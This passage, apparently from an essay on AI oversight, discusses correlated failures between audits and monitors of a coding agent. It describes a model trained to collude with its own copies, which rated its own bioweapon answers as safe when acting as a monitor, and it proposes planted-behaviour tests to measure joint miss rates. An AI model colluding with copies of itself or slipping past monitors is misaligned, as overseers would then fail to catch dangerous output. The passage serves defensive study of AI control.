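Using one model for several jobs can create the same problem. FAR.AI trained a version of Gemma 3 27B to collude with copies of itself. As a monitor, it classified nearly all answers accurately, but it rated its own detailed answers about biological weapons as safe, even though nothing in the input identified which model had written them. It correctly rated another model's answer to one of the same questions as unsafe. FAR.AI trained this fault deliberately, but it is still a good reason not to have the coding agent's own model write the audit scenarios, grade the results and screen the alarms.

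Agreement between two checks can also be weaker evidence than it seems. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. Employees probably notice the conspicuous harmful sessions, which are also the easiest for a monitor to flag, so we can infer little from this result about how well the monitor catches subtle failures. It would be good evidence of a high detection rate if employees noticed harmful sessions at random.

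The coding agent's company can measure how often the audit and the monitor miss the same behaviour by having a separate team plant 50 kinds of harmful behaviour in test copies of the agent, without telling the auditors or the monitor's engineers what they are. If the audit misses 20 kinds and the monitor misses 10, including eight that the audit also missed, the joint miss rate is 16%, twice the 8% expected if the misses were independent. The team can then examine what the eight have in common. If they all happen in long sessions, for instance, both checks need examples from long sessions. The company can also use records that don't depend on the model, such as its customers' logs of who opened which password file.
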